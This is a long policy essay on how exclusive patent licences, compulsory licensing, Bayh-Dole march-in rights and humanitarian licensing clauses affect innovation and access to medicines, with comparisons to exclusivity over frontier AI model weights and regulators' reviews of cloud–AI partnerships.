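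In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the US telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, including those on the transistor. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared the licensed patents with others of the same age and technology that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations by other companies rose by about 17% in the first five years, mostly because young and small companies built on Bell's work.

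The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Free licences were of little use to Bell's rivals in telecommunications because Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturing arm. A rival that used the patents to design a better telephone switch had hardly anyone to sell it to.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied an earlier case in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012). During the First World War, the US government confiscated patents owned by German firms and later arranged for American companies to license them nonexclusively. Using data on nearly 130,000 inventions, Moser and Voena compared narrow areas of chemistry where American companies received these licences with areas where they did not. The licences raised patenting by American inventors by about 20%. The benefit took years to appear, partly because the patents left out much of the practical knowledge that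 chemists needed to make the products.

Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser used German records to test whether compulsory licensing discourages the original owners from inventing. They found that patenting in Germany rose by 28% in the affected fields, perhaps because the owners now had to compete. But the confiscation was a wartime event that nobody expected to become routine. A government that regularly opened successful patents to other firms could still deter investment, as the Bayh-Dole Coalition fears.

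### Why the results differ

Separating access from ownership resolves much of the disagreement. Surveys cited by Mowery and colleagues found that biomedical researchers rarely check whether an experiment would infringe a patent. They can read the patent and do the experiment without permission, at the risk that someone objects. But a researcher who needs a mouse or a cell line has to ask for it, and the holder can refuse. In the same surveys, requests to researchers in industry failed about twice as often as requests to academics. This explains how gene patents could have little effect while Celera's contract and DuPont's terms had a large one.

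Patents slow later research more when a newcomer must negotiate with many owners or with a much larger company. Galasso and Schankerman found this effect in fields where products combine many components and many firms own the patents. For example, a small electronics firm may need permission from a large competitor that does not know what the new product is worth and asks for too much. Drug development usually involves fewer patents.

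Frontier AI resembles the cases in which exclusivity did the most harm. Researchers cannot study or modify a model's internal workings without its weights, even if they can read about the model freely. The companies that hold the weights are also much larger than most of the companies that want to build on them. Hosted access helps, as supplying a research mouse on reasonable terms would, but the developer decides which experiments to allow. The evidence on exclusive patent licences is more reassuring, but it comes from inventions that the public could read about in full.

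### Myriad and the breast-cancer genes

The best-known dispute over an exclusive gene licence involved ownership, exclusivity and restricted data at different times. In 1990 Mary-Claire King's group at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a gene on chromosome 17 could cause inherited breast cancer. Several teams raced to find it. Researchers at the University of Utah and Myriad Genetics, a company that one of them had co-founded, found it first, in 1994, working with scientists at NIH and elsewhere. The gene, BRCA1, and a second one, BRCA2, were patented, and the university licensed its rights exclusively to Myriad.

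Myriad sent warning letters to other laboratories that tested patients and sued to enforce the patents. The University of Pennsylvania was among those that stopped offering the test. Myriad became in effect the only commercial provider in the United States and charged more than $3,000 for a full analysis. A woman considering surgery because of her result could not easily get a second opinion from another laboratory.

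The lack of competition also affected quality. In 2006 King and colleagues tested 300 people from families with many cancers whose commercial BRCA tests had found nothing. In about 12% of them, the standard test had missed a large deletion or duplication in one of the BRCA genes. Myriad introduced an additional test for such changes that year. It had less reason to add one sooner because patients could not go to another company.

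Basic research suffered less. Myriad generally did not pursue academics who studied the genes without reporting results to patients, and scientists published thousands of papers on the genes. The case is consistent with Sampat and Williams's finding about research, even though the patents restricted who could offer a test.

In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation challenged Myriad's patents on behalf of doctors, patients and scientific societies. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it, although some synthetic copies remain eligible. Competitors announced tests the same day, one for $995. Myriad sued several of them over its remaining patents, lost an important ruling in 2014 and settled.

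Myriad still had an advantage that the court's ruling did not affect, which was its data. Laboratories often find a rare genetic variant and cannot tell whether it is dangerous, and the best evidence is what happened to other people who carried it. Myriad had tested more people than anyone else, and it had stopped contributing to a public database of variants in about 2004. Robert Cook-Deegan and colleagues reported in a 2013 article on clinical data as trade secrets that about 3% of Myriad's tests gave an uncertain result, compared with about 20% at some European laboratories. Doctors and patients began sending copies of Myriad's reports to public databases to rebuild the evidence. The exclusive licence had allowed one company to collect data that remained exclusive after the patents were invalidated. A sole licensee of an AI model could gain a similar advantage from its users' data, unless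 the licence requires it to share that data.

### CRISPR and the surrogate companies

CRISPR is a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, which lets scientists disable or change almost any gene. Jennifer Doudna of Berkeley and Emmanuelle Charpentier published the basic technique in 2012. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to Harvard and MIT, reported using it in human cells soon afterwards. Both groups applied for patents, and their institutions have disputed the most valuable rights ever since. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside a decision in the Broad's favour and sent the dispute back to the patent office.

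The owners did not license the technique disease by disease. They gave broad rights to companies that their own scientists had helped to found.

| Owner | Company | Exclusive rights |
|---|---|---|
| University of California and its partners | Caribou Biosciences | All fields; Caribou passed human therapies to Intellia |
| Emmanuelle Charpentier | CRISPR Therapeutics | Human therapies |
| Emmanuelle Charpentier | ERS Genomics | Most other uses |
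| Broad Institute and its partners | Editas Medicine | Human therapies |

Contreras and Jacob Sherkow called these companies surrogates in *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery* (2017) because they took over the university's job of deciding who else could use the invention. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and no start-up could develop treatments for more than a few of them. Anyone who wanted to work on another gene would have to ask the surrogate for a sublicence. The surrogate had investors to satisfy and might see the applicant as a competitor. Contreras and Sherkow proposed that universities limit each exclusive licence to the genes the company intends to work on.

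The institutions had left others some access to CRISPR. Academic laboratories could obtain materials cheaply through Addgene, a nonprofit repository, and the Broad licensed its patents nonexclusively for commercial research. The Broad also let other companies, after an initial period, ask for rights to a gene that Editas was not pursuing. Editas then had to start work on the gene or let the Broad license it to the applicant. This is a diligence milestone for each gene, but it takes effect only if another company applies, and the applicant has to reveal its plans to a potential competitor.

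Nobody has measured how many treatments the arrangement prevented. The first approved CRISPR treatment, Casgevy for sickle-cell disease, shows that companies could overcome it by paying for a licence. Vertex developed Casgevy with CRISPR Therapeutics, which held Charpentier's rights. In December 2023, days after US approval, Vertex agreed to pay Editas $50 million upfront, plus later payments, for a nonexclusive licence to the Broad's patents. A smaller company with an untested idea probably could not afford those terms.

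### What regulators found in AI partnerships

Competition authorities have asked whether large cloud companies could gain similar control over AI through their partnerships with developers. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

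The cloud companies had obtained large shareholdings or rights to revenue, and various rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff saw three dangers for competition: other firms might find it harder to obtain computing power and skilled engineers, the developers might find it expensive to change cloud providers, and the cloud companies might see confidential technical and business information that their competitors could not get.

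The report described these as areas to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Unlike the studies of genes and mice, it did not estimate effects on prices or research. The partnerships also differed in exclusivity. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the FTC began its study, whereas Anthropic had deals with two competing cloud providers, which limited either provider's ability to shut out the other.

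Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw similar risks. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It feared that firms already powerful in related markets could use such deals to protect their position. But its merger powers apply only when one company gains enough influence over another, and most of the partnerships it examined fell outside them.

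| Partnership | CMA decision |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | No power to review: Microsoft had not gained material influence (May 2024) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to review: the companies' UK business was too small (September 2024) |
| Google and Anthropic | No power to review: Google had not gained material influence (November 2024) |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No power to review: Microsoft had influence but had not gained control (March 2025) |

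The CMA took about fifteen months to decide the OpenAI case. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but noted that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power after the two loosened their cloud agreement in January 2025. It added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The European Commission had also decided that the deal was not a merger, but in June 2024 it said it would ask for more information about how the exclusivity clauses affected competitors.

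Later action has mostly concerned cloud computing as a whole. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry concluded that Microsoft's software licensing terms disadvantaged competing cloud providers, and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon. That October, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive agreement had restricted OpenAI's supply of computing power and raised the price they paid. Microsoft and OpenAI ended the remaining exclusivity themselves in April 2026, after their disagreement over Amazon.

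## Why march-in rights have never been used

When a licence does harm, competition authorities have to rely on general antitrust law, but a US agency that paid for the invention has a more direct remedy, the march-in right. The agency can require the patent owner or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to someone else, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. No agency has used this right in more than 45 years.

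### The grounds and the procedure

The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section provides four grounds, and an agency needs only one.

| Ground | Hypothetical case | Does the statute suspend the decision during an appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application and will not do so within a reasonable time | A licensee shelves a new battery | Yes |
| The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need | A vaccine runs short in an epidemic | No |
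| They are not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations | A regulation requires a safety device that the owner will not supply | Yes |
| An exclusive licensee breaks its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained one and has no waiver | A licensee moves its factory abroad | No |

The new licence can be exclusive or nonexclusive, and the agency can limit it to one field of use. Its terms must be "reasonable under the circumstances", so the new licensee may have to pay a royalty.

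Most disputes have been about the words "practical application" in the first ground. The Act defines this as making the product, or using the process or machine, under conditions that show that the invention is in use and that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". An owner can therefore fail the test by leaving an invention unused or by offering it on unreasonable terms.

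The eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the procedure:

1. The agency writes to the funding recipient about the problem and asks for an informal consultation. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it may start a formal proceeding.
2. Within 120 days of a consultation, the agency must either start a proceeding or tell the recipient in writing that it will not march in on the information it has.
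3. To start a proceeding, it sends the recipient and any exclusive licensee a notice that gives its reasons and the fields of use concerned.
4. They have 30 days to object. If they raise a genuine dispute about important facts, an official investigates, and they can bring lawyers and witnesses.
5. The official sends findings to the head of the agency, and both sides have 30 days to submit arguments.
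6. The head of the agency decides within 90 days of the fact-finding or any oral argument, whichever is later. If the agency misses this deadline, it can never march in on the same facts and reasons.
7. The recipient, the inventor or an exclusive licensee has 60 days to petition the US Court of Federal Claims.

If everyone took the full time allowed, these stages would last about nine months before the court case, not counting fact-finding, which has no time limit.

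Congress wanted some march-in decisions to take effect during an appeal, including those about health and safety. The regulation instead suspends every decision against the patent owner until all appeals have ended. An agency facing a shortage could win at each stage and still wait years to license a second manufacturer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulation, so it could probably remove this delay without a new law.

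Owners also have rights that petitioners lack. An owner can appeal a decision to march in, but the section provides no appeal for a patient or company whose petition the agency refuses. An agency therefore runs less legal risk by refusing a petition than by granting it. Testimony about how far the owner has developed the invention is closed to the public, including companies that want a licence.

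### CellPro, Norvir, Fabrazyme and Xtandi

Agencies have received about a dozen march-in petitions and declined them all, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Most asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, to lower the price of a drug or other medical product. But the first important case was a dispute between two companies.

CellPro made a device that separates stem cells from bone marrow, for use in cancer patients whose treatment destroys their marrow. Johns Hopkins University held patents on the underlying method, which came from NIH-funded research, and Baxter had exclusive rights to them. CellPro was losing a patent lawsuit when it petitioned HHS in March 1997. One of its lawyers was Birch Bayh, the former senator who had co-sponsored the Act.

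NIH refused CellPro's petition that August. It found that Hopkins and Baxter were taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, since Baxter already sold its own device in Europe and had applied for US approval. It also warned that helping one company could make others less willing to invest in federally funded technology. Patients kept access to CellPro's device because the court, with Hopkins and Baxter's agreement, let the company keep supplying it until regulators approved an alternative. The petition may have encouraged them to agree, but a judge would have hesitated anyway to remove the only approved device from hospitals. CellPro went bankrupt the following year.

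The Norvir petitions were about price. NIH had supported the early development of Norvir, an HIV drug, and in December 2003 Abbott raised its US price by about 400%. Doctors mainly used small doses of Norvir to strengthen other HIV drugs, so the increase also made competitors' treatments more expensive. In January 2004 Essential Inventions, a nonprofit led by the campaigner James Love, asked NIH to license generic manufacturers.

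NIH refused the petition within months. It considered Norvir to have reached practical application because the drug was on the market and patients were taking it, and it regarded march-in as an inappropriate way to control prices. Abbott did exempt some public programmes from the price increase, including those that buy HIV drugs for people with low incomes. But patients and doctors were also protesting, so the exemptions cannot be credited to the petition alone.

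In 2012 several groups, including KEI and UAEM, tried again, asking NIH to adopt a general rule of licensing competitors whenever Americans paid more for a federally funded drug than people in other wealthy countries did. NIH refused in 2013 for much the same reason as before, and no concession like Abbott's appears to have followed.

Fabrazyme treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder that damages the kidneys and heart. Genzyme made the drug under an exclusive licence from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and had to ration it after a virus contaminated its factory in 2009. Because of the shortage, three patients petitioned in August 2010 for other manufacturers to be given licences.

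Patients were going without their full doses, so this was probably the clearest case yet of an unmet health need. NIH still refused in December. No other company had asked for a licence, and none could have completed testing and won approval before Genzyme expected to restore supplies. NIH did require regular reports on the shortage, and Mount Sinai said it would not seek an injunction against another company that won approval to sell the drug during the shortage. This is the best example of a petition producing a concession, although the promise had little immediate value because no manufacturer was ready to use it.

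The longest campaign concerned the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. HHS and the Defense Department, which had funded the university research behind the drug, received several petitions to march in between 2016 and 2021. Xtandi could cost as much as $178,000 a year without insurance. A supporter of march-in told GAO that the US price had reached about $190,000 by 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other high-income countries.

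Both departments refused. In its final decision in March 2023, HHS wrote that Xtandi was widely available and that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, because the proceeding would take up much of the patents' remaining life. The company did not cut its price in response, though the dispute led to UAEM's Affordable Access Plan. Medicare later used a separate 2022 law to negotiate a price for Xtandi of roughly half the list price, effective January 2027.

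### What counts as reasonable terms

The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) sets out two readings of the Act's definition of "practical application." Supporters of price-based march-in argue that an excessive price is an unreasonable term, so a drug that patients cannot afford has not reached practical application. Opponents argue that a product meets the definition once people can buy it, and that Congress never meant the Act to control prices. NIH has in effect sided with the opponents, rejecting every petition based on price on the ground that price alone is not enough if patients can obtain the product.

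The wording favours the petitioners somewhat. People normally count price among the terms of a sale, and if putting a product on the market were enough, the words "on reasonable terms" would add little. The opponents have a better argument in that the Act never mentions price or gives a benchmark for a reasonable one, which is odd if Congress wanted agencies to regulate it. Bayh and the other sponsor, Robert Dole, wrote in 2002 that they had not intended the government to set prices, but their recollection two decades later is weaker evidence of what Congress meant than the text it passed.

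Successive administrations have tried to settle whether a company's pricing alone can justify march-in. In January 2021 NIST proposed a rule that it could not. The proposal received more than 81,000 comments, many of them hostile, and NIST left the provision out of the final rule, *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023).

In December 2023 NIST and other agencies published draft guidance under which agencies could consider price when deciding whether to march in. An agency would ask whether the Act covered the invention, whether one of the four grounds applied, and whether marching in would serve the Act's aims. Price could count in assessing practical application. Under the health ground, the agency could also examine whether a company was exploiting a need with an "extreme and unjustified" price, for example by raising it sharply after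 a disaster.

The draft was more cautious than the argument about it suggests. It would not have bound any agency and did not define an unreasonable price. Love's group criticised it for not comparing American prices with those abroad. Two of its eight worked scenarios discussed price, one about water purification and the other about respiratory masks, both in public health emergencies. None of the three scenarios about drugs considered price as a reason to march in.

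GAO reviewed the public comments on the draft in February 2026. Of the 51,762 comments for or against it, about 91% were in favour, but 98% of all comments copied one of nine templates. One template in favour accounted for more than 42,000 comments. Of the 1,022 comments that people had written themselves, 64% supported the draft. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. Most of these warned that companies would be less willing to license federally funded inventions, and 16 predicted higher drug prices.

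Some officials at the agencies that helped write the draft also disagreed with including price. NIST revised the draft in 2024, but officials told GAO that there was too little consensus to finish it and that the change of administration in January 2025 had required them to reconsider. As of December 2025, NIST had no timetable. The law firm Hogan Lovells' 2026 outlook, *Renewed focus on Bayh-Dole and federally funded inventions*, concludes that the framework did not move forward.

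### How few drugs march-in could reach

Even final guidance would have affected few drugs. An agency can march in only on patents the Act covers. If a company holds other patents on the same drug, a competitor with a compulsory licence to the federally funded patent still cannot sell a copy.

GAO describes three studies of how many drugs have patents that disclose federal funding. The Congressional Research Service and a team at HHS each found 39 approved drugs with at least one such patent that was unexpired. The HHS team counted 63 versions of these drugs, of which only 13 were covered solely by such patents. An academic study examined the 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022. It found that 68 of them (8%) had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18 (2%) had the disclosure in every patent.

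These counts could be too low, because some patent owners fail to disclose federal support, or too high, because a patent that discloses it does not always cover a subject invention. An agency would have to investigate the link to federal funding before it could begin march-in proceedings. The number of drugs is also a poor measure of the money involved, since one widely used cancer drug can cost the public more than a dozen rarely used ones.

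March-in applies to more than medicines. GAO counted 129,643 US patents with application dates from 2000 to 2024 that disclosed federal funding, and many cover computers, measuring instruments and electrical machinery. March-in may be less useful for an AI model whose value lies in secret weights, because it applies only to inventions. Even for medicines, a licence to every relevant patent would not give a generic drug maker regulatory approval or a factory, as the Fabrazyme case showed.

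### The threat to Harvard

The government came closest to using march-in rights in a case that involved no petition about price or shortage. On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard's president, Alan Garber, in a letter that the department was starting the march-in process. The patents at stake were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Taipei Times (2025). *March-In Rights Revisited*, by the law firm Quarles, reports Lutnick's allegations that Harvard had missed deadlines for disclosing inventions or claiming title, neglected the preference for US industry, and failed to take effective steps towards practical application. Lutnick gave Harvard until September 5 to report every patent from federally funded research, along with its commercial status and licence terms.

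The letter combined two powers, as the law firm MBHB explains in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. March-in would have added licensees and left Harvard as the owner. Lutnick also threatened to take title to inventions that Harvard had not disclosed or claimed on time. Taking title would be more drastic but could be easier to justify, because the department would need to prove only a missed deadline.

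The march-in threat was legally weak. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* notes that an agency must first try to resolve the matter informally, then give the facts and fields of use in its formal notice. Lutnick did neither. He declared Harvard in breach while asking for the information that would show whether it was. The Act also lets an agency march in only on inventions it funded, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH, which is not part of the Commerce Department.

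The administration was already in a wider conflict with Harvard. It had terminated the university's federal grants, which a court restored, according to Zhang's *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (2025). Harvard called the patent action retaliation and said it was committed to complying with the law. Ouellette, the Stanford law professor, told Higher Ed Dive that she saw a political motive for the action and no stated legal theory to support it.

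Lutnick's letter to Harvard worried people who disagree about drug prices. Justin Mendoza of UAEM, who wants the government to march in on overpriced medicines, thought the letter lacked specifics and looked like an abuse of the Act. The Bayh-Dole Coalition accepted that the government must check compliance but wanted it to apply the law evenly, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025).

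The review appears to have stalled. The department had not acted on the threat when Higher Ed Dive reported on it in mid-December 2025, and GAO wrote two months later that no agency had ever marched in. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Bayh-Dole Bulletin* for summer 2026 listed the group's priorities without mentioning Harvard or march-in. That is indirect evidence, but the coalition would have had strong reason to protest if the government had taken a patent. There is no public sign that the department has granted a licence, taken title or formally closed the review.

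### Rival explanations for disuse

Legal uncertainty is a plausible reason for refusing petitions about price. No court has interpreted the march-in provisions, and the first agency to act would have to defend its reading of "reasonable terms". A loss would narrow the power every agency can now threaten to use. But NIH did not need to interpret those words in the CellPro and Fabrazyme cases, where it relied mainly on the facts.

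HHS cited delay as one of its reasons in the Xtandi case. Delay explains less about the Norvir case in 2004, when the patents still had years to run. Agencies also have a faster tool for meeting the government's own needs, the own-use licence. In *Comments of James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) on the Proposal*, Love mentions requests between 1999 and 2007 for the government to use this right more broadly for several drugs. Officials who wanted lower prices could have tried that route for public programmes, so slow procedure does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

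In 1997 NIH gave the fear of deterring investors as a reason not to march in, and universities repeated it in 2024. The universities' comments were predictions from interested parties, and 32 of the 52 mentioned the effect on their own licensing offices' finances. As the earlier worked example showed, the danger depends on how likely investors think intervention is. After decades of refusals, most probably think it very unlikely. A single licence to relieve a shortage might barely change their minds, but one granted because of a high price could worry every company with a federally funded drug.

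Agencies may also be reluctant to march in partly because they are close to the institutions they fund. NIH depends on universities to carry out its research and on their scientists to review its grant applications, and marching in would mean overruling those universities. Officials would be unlikely to give this as a reason, so its absence from the written refusals proves little. In the Harvard case, an administration on bad terms with the university threatened march-in when no patient or company had petitioned for it, which is some evidence that good relations had previously held agencies back. But that threat also stalled, so good relations cannot have been the only obstacle.

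Finally, march-in may work without being used. Several people told GAO that the power gives agencies valuable leverage to get inventions commercialised. One university official said the university rarely has to remind licensees of their milestones. The threat of march-in might explain this, but the university can also terminate the licence, which is a more immediate danger to the licensee.

The petitions suggest that the threat of march-in does more to protect supply than to lower prices. CellPro's device stayed available, and Mount Sinai promised not to block another manufacturer. But Abbott shielded only some public buyers from its price increase, and Xtandi remained expensive through seven years of petitions. After NIH repeatedly said it would not march in over price alone, companies had good reason to doubt the threat.

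No single explanation fits every case. For petitions about price, the best explanation is probably NIH's settled view of its powers. The procedure reinforces this, because owners can appeal and petitioners have no comparable right. The Fabrazyme case suggests a more practical limit, because a second manufacturer with a patent licence could not be approved quickly.

### Evidence that would separate them

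Records of informal consultations would be the most useful evidence of whether the threat of march-in works. If owners often increased supply or granted licences soon after an agency contacted them, and similar owners it had not contacted did not, the threat would explain much of the change. Outsiders mainly see the public petitions, which are likely to be the disputes that private pressure failed to resolve. Agencies could publish the number of consultations and their outcomes without revealing companies' secrets.

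Internal memos could show whether officials doubted their legal authority, expected the process to take too long or worried about a university's reaction. If NIST changed the regulation so that health and safety decisions took effect during appeals, and agencies still refused strong petitions, delay could not be the main reason.

Researchers could also study investors directly by comparing funding for start-ups that rely on federally funded patents with funding for similar start-ups that do not, before and after the draft guidance of December 2023 and the Harvard letter of August 2025. A fall in funding for the first group alone would support the universities' warning. If there were no fall, investors may not mind march-in, or they may only have doubted that the government would use it.

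All the evidence from unused threats has that ambiguity. Nobody has observed how a court would rule, how soon a competitor could enter, how far prices would fall or whether later licensees would stay away. GAO therefore treats every estimate of the effects as hypothetical. Even the first real case might be a poor guide to later ones, because an agency would probably choose a case with unusually strong facts, such as a shortage with a second manufacturer ready to start production.

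## What humanitarian licensing clauses have achieved

A university or charity that wants poor patients to get a drug can write a humanitarian clause into the licence instead of waiting for an agency to use its march-in rights. These clauses are meant to secure supply or affordable prices for poor or underserved users. Interest in them grew after a dispute over a licence that had none.

### Yale, stavudine and South Africa

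In 1988 Yale gave Bristol-Myers Squibb an exclusive licence to stavudine (d4T) for use against HIV. By 1998 it was the most frequently prescribed HIV drug in the world, according to *In The Public Interest* (Contreras, 2023), but few South Africans could afford it. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African campaign group, put the local price in October 2000 at more than $3 a day. Thailand's state drug maker was selling a daily dose for about 36 cents.

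In December 2000 Doctors Without Borders asked Bristol-Myers Squibb for permission to import generic versions of stavudine into South Africa. The following February it asked Yale, which owned the South African patent, as Yale Daily News reported. Yale refused because of its contract with the company, according to KFF Health News' *Advocates, Students Lobby Yale University to Allow South Africa to Import Stavudine*. Students and faculty then protested, pointing out that Yale earned about $40 million a year from the drug.

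In March 2001 the company cut its combined price for stavudine and another HIV drug to $1 a day, including 15 cents for stavudine. It also agreed to let generic versions into South Africa. The price of stavudine there fell by about 95%, although the 1988 licence did not require the company to lower it.

The protest at Yale was only part of the pressure. Drug companies were suing the South African government over a law that allowed cheaper imports, and Indian manufacturers had begun to offer HIV drugs at a fraction of the branded price. MSF (2001) credited that year's general price drop to international pressure and generic competition. A licensor cannot count on such circumstances. If Yale had kept South Africa out of the exclusive territory, it could have licensed a generic manufacturer itself.

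UAEM, which grew out of the protests, accused Yale of forgetting this lesson in 2006, when the university licensed a related compound to a Japanese company.

### How the clauses work

| Clause | What the company accepts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved territory | Its exclusive rights leave out certain poor countries, where the licensor can license others | No other manufacturer is interested, or the company holds further patents there |
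| Promise not to enforce patents | It keeps its patents but will not sue firms that supply certain countries | Those firms get no help with manufacturing, and the company may withdraw an informal promise |
| Price ceiling or tiers | It charges no more than an agreed amount, or charges poorer countries less | It decides not to sell where the price is low |
| Supply commitment | It sets aside a quantity or share of its output for certain buyers | A factory fails, or a government blocks exports |
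| Access plan | It writes a plan for reaching patients, which the licensor approves | The plan is too vague to enforce |
| Return of rights | The funder can pass the technology to someone else if the company stops work or fails to supply | Nobody else knows how to make the product |

A price ceiling can be a fixed sum or a margin above cost. A fixed sum is easy to check but may become unworkable if costs rise. A ceiling of cost plus 10% adjusts automatically, but the licensor has to audit the costs. If a dose costs $2 to make, the ceiling is $2.20, but it doubles to $4.40 if the company can add $2 of general overheads to the cost of each dose. Tiered prices also require a way to stop traders from buying the product in a poor country and reselling it in a rich one.

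A funder that negotiates for the return of rights can ask for test data, cell lines and manufacturing instructions, which a march-in right would not give it. These matter especially for vaccines, because a new manufacturer with only a patent licence could need years to reproduce the process.

### What universities put in their licences

The 2007 Nine Points document ends by urging universities to provide for neglected patients and poor regions. Because it also suggests contract wording, Contreras could test whether universities had followed it. He collected 220 licences, mostly biomedical and nearly all exclusive, that 85 institutions signed between 1991 and 2018.

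| Clause | Share of licences that contained it |
|---|---|
| Research rights reserved for all nonprofit and government bodies | 43% before the document, 73% after |
| Penalties for missing development milestones | 21%, with little change |
| Exceptions to exclusivity for public health or medical use | 6% |
| Low-cost or free access for underprivileged people | None |

Of the 220 licences, universities signed 102 after the document appeared. If those 102 were a random sample of similar licences, the true share with an access clause would very probably be below 3%.

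Even the increase in research rights may be due only in small part to the pledge. The share of licences reserving these rights rose from 48% to 79% among universities that signed it and from 40% to 65% among those that did not. Contreras thinks the pledge changed norms across the whole profession. Another likely cause is *Madey v. Duke*, the 2002 court decision that rejected a general research exemption. Universities had their own reason to respond to that decision, whereas an access clause mainly benefits people outside the negotiation.

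The sample probably misses some humanitarian licences. Most of the contracts came from filings that US companies must make when a licence is important to their business, so a small agreement with a charity would rarely appear. The University of California, Berkeley, began a programme of socially responsible licensing in 2003 and had completed ten agreements by the end of 2005. UCLA's Affordable Access Plan dates from 2020, too late for the study.

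One of Berkeley's best-known licences had a disappointing result. The university waived royalties on a way to make the malaria drug artemisinin with engineered yeast instead of extracting it from plants. The French company Sanofi built up production and promised to sell the drug at no profit. The waiver did what Berkeley intended, but the price of artemisinin from farmed plants fell below Sanofi's costs, and in 2015 the company made none.

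Later pledges are hard to assess. In 2009 six universities promised to measure the effects of their access policies and review their principles every two years, but Contreras knew of no public evidence that they had done so systematically. In 2020 Harvard, MIT and Stanford promised quick, royalty-free licences for most technologies useful against COVID-19. Another 21 institutions joined them, but nobody has published how many licences were granted under the pledge.

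### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool spares generic manufacturers from negotiating with each patent owner. Unitaid, a global health agency, set it up in 2010 for HIV drugs, and it later expanded to hepatitis C, tuberculosis and other diseases. The pool asks a patent owner for permission to supply a list of low- and middle-income countries, then offers nonexclusive sublicences to qualified manufacturers. Sublicences cover up to 131 countries. More than 60% of the licences are royalty-free, and most of the others have royalties of about 5% of sales.

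Patent owners join the Medicines Patent Pool voluntarily. NIH was the first, in 2010, with patents related to the HIV drug darunavir. Johnson & Johnson held other patents on the drug and declined to join, so NIH's permission alone was not enough for manufacturers to make generic versions. In 2012 the company promised not to enforce its darunavir patents in sub-Saharan Africa and the world's least developed countries, provided manufacturers met quality standards.

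The best evidence on the Medicines Patent Pool comes from *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020), which compared products in the pool with products outside it, using data on 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Once the pool covered a product in a country, the probability that at least one generic company had a licence there rose more than fivefold.

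Galasso and Schankerman tested whether the pool had chosen drugs that generic companies already wanted. They examined 83 products that the pool had tried to obtain in 2010, of which only 38.5% eventually entered the pool. The effect was about the same when they compared the products that entered with those for which negotiations failed.

Supply increased proportionately less than licensing. Where sales data were available, generic licensees became only about 40% more likely to launch a product. The main reason is that each licence covers many countries. For example, if a company wants to sell in ten countries but has to sign for a hundred, all hundred count as newly licensed in the study, although patients in ninety of them see no new product. The original manufacturers also became less active in countries that the pool covered, which offset some of the gain. In the published version of the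 study, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, Galasso and Schankerman (2024) also found much smaller effects on launches and sales than on licensing.

*Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, a set of presentation slides by Galasso and Schankerman (2022), estimates that the pool had produced benefits of at least $27 million by 2018. Its operating costs from 2010 to 2015 were about $23 million. The true benefit was probably much larger, because the sales data covered only 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones and none in sub-Saharan Africa, and left out many of the countries the pool serves.

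Patent owners' commercial interests limit which countries the pool's licences cover. Drug companies often exclude countries that the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income because they hope to sell there themselves. Galasso and Schankerman compared countries with incomes within $500 of the line between lower-middle and upper-middle income. The licences covered 56% of product-country combinations just below the line and 18% just above it, so patients can lose access because their country has become slightly richer.

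In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019), Lucy Xiaolu Wang, an economist at UMass Amherst, used data on HIV drugs and concluded that the pool's benefits to consumers and companies far exceeded its operating costs. According to UMass Amherst, adding a drug to the pool raised the generic share of purchases in a country by about seven percentage points, for example from 70% to 77%. Wang writes in The Conversation that the data covered more than 100 countries from 2000 to 2017, and that the effect was larger outside sub-Saharan Africa, where generics started with a smaller share of the market.

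Wang also found no sign that the pool discouraged research. Companies outside the pool ran more trials combining its drugs with other drugs, while participating companies shifted towards new compounds. This matches what happened when academics gained easier access to engineered mice.

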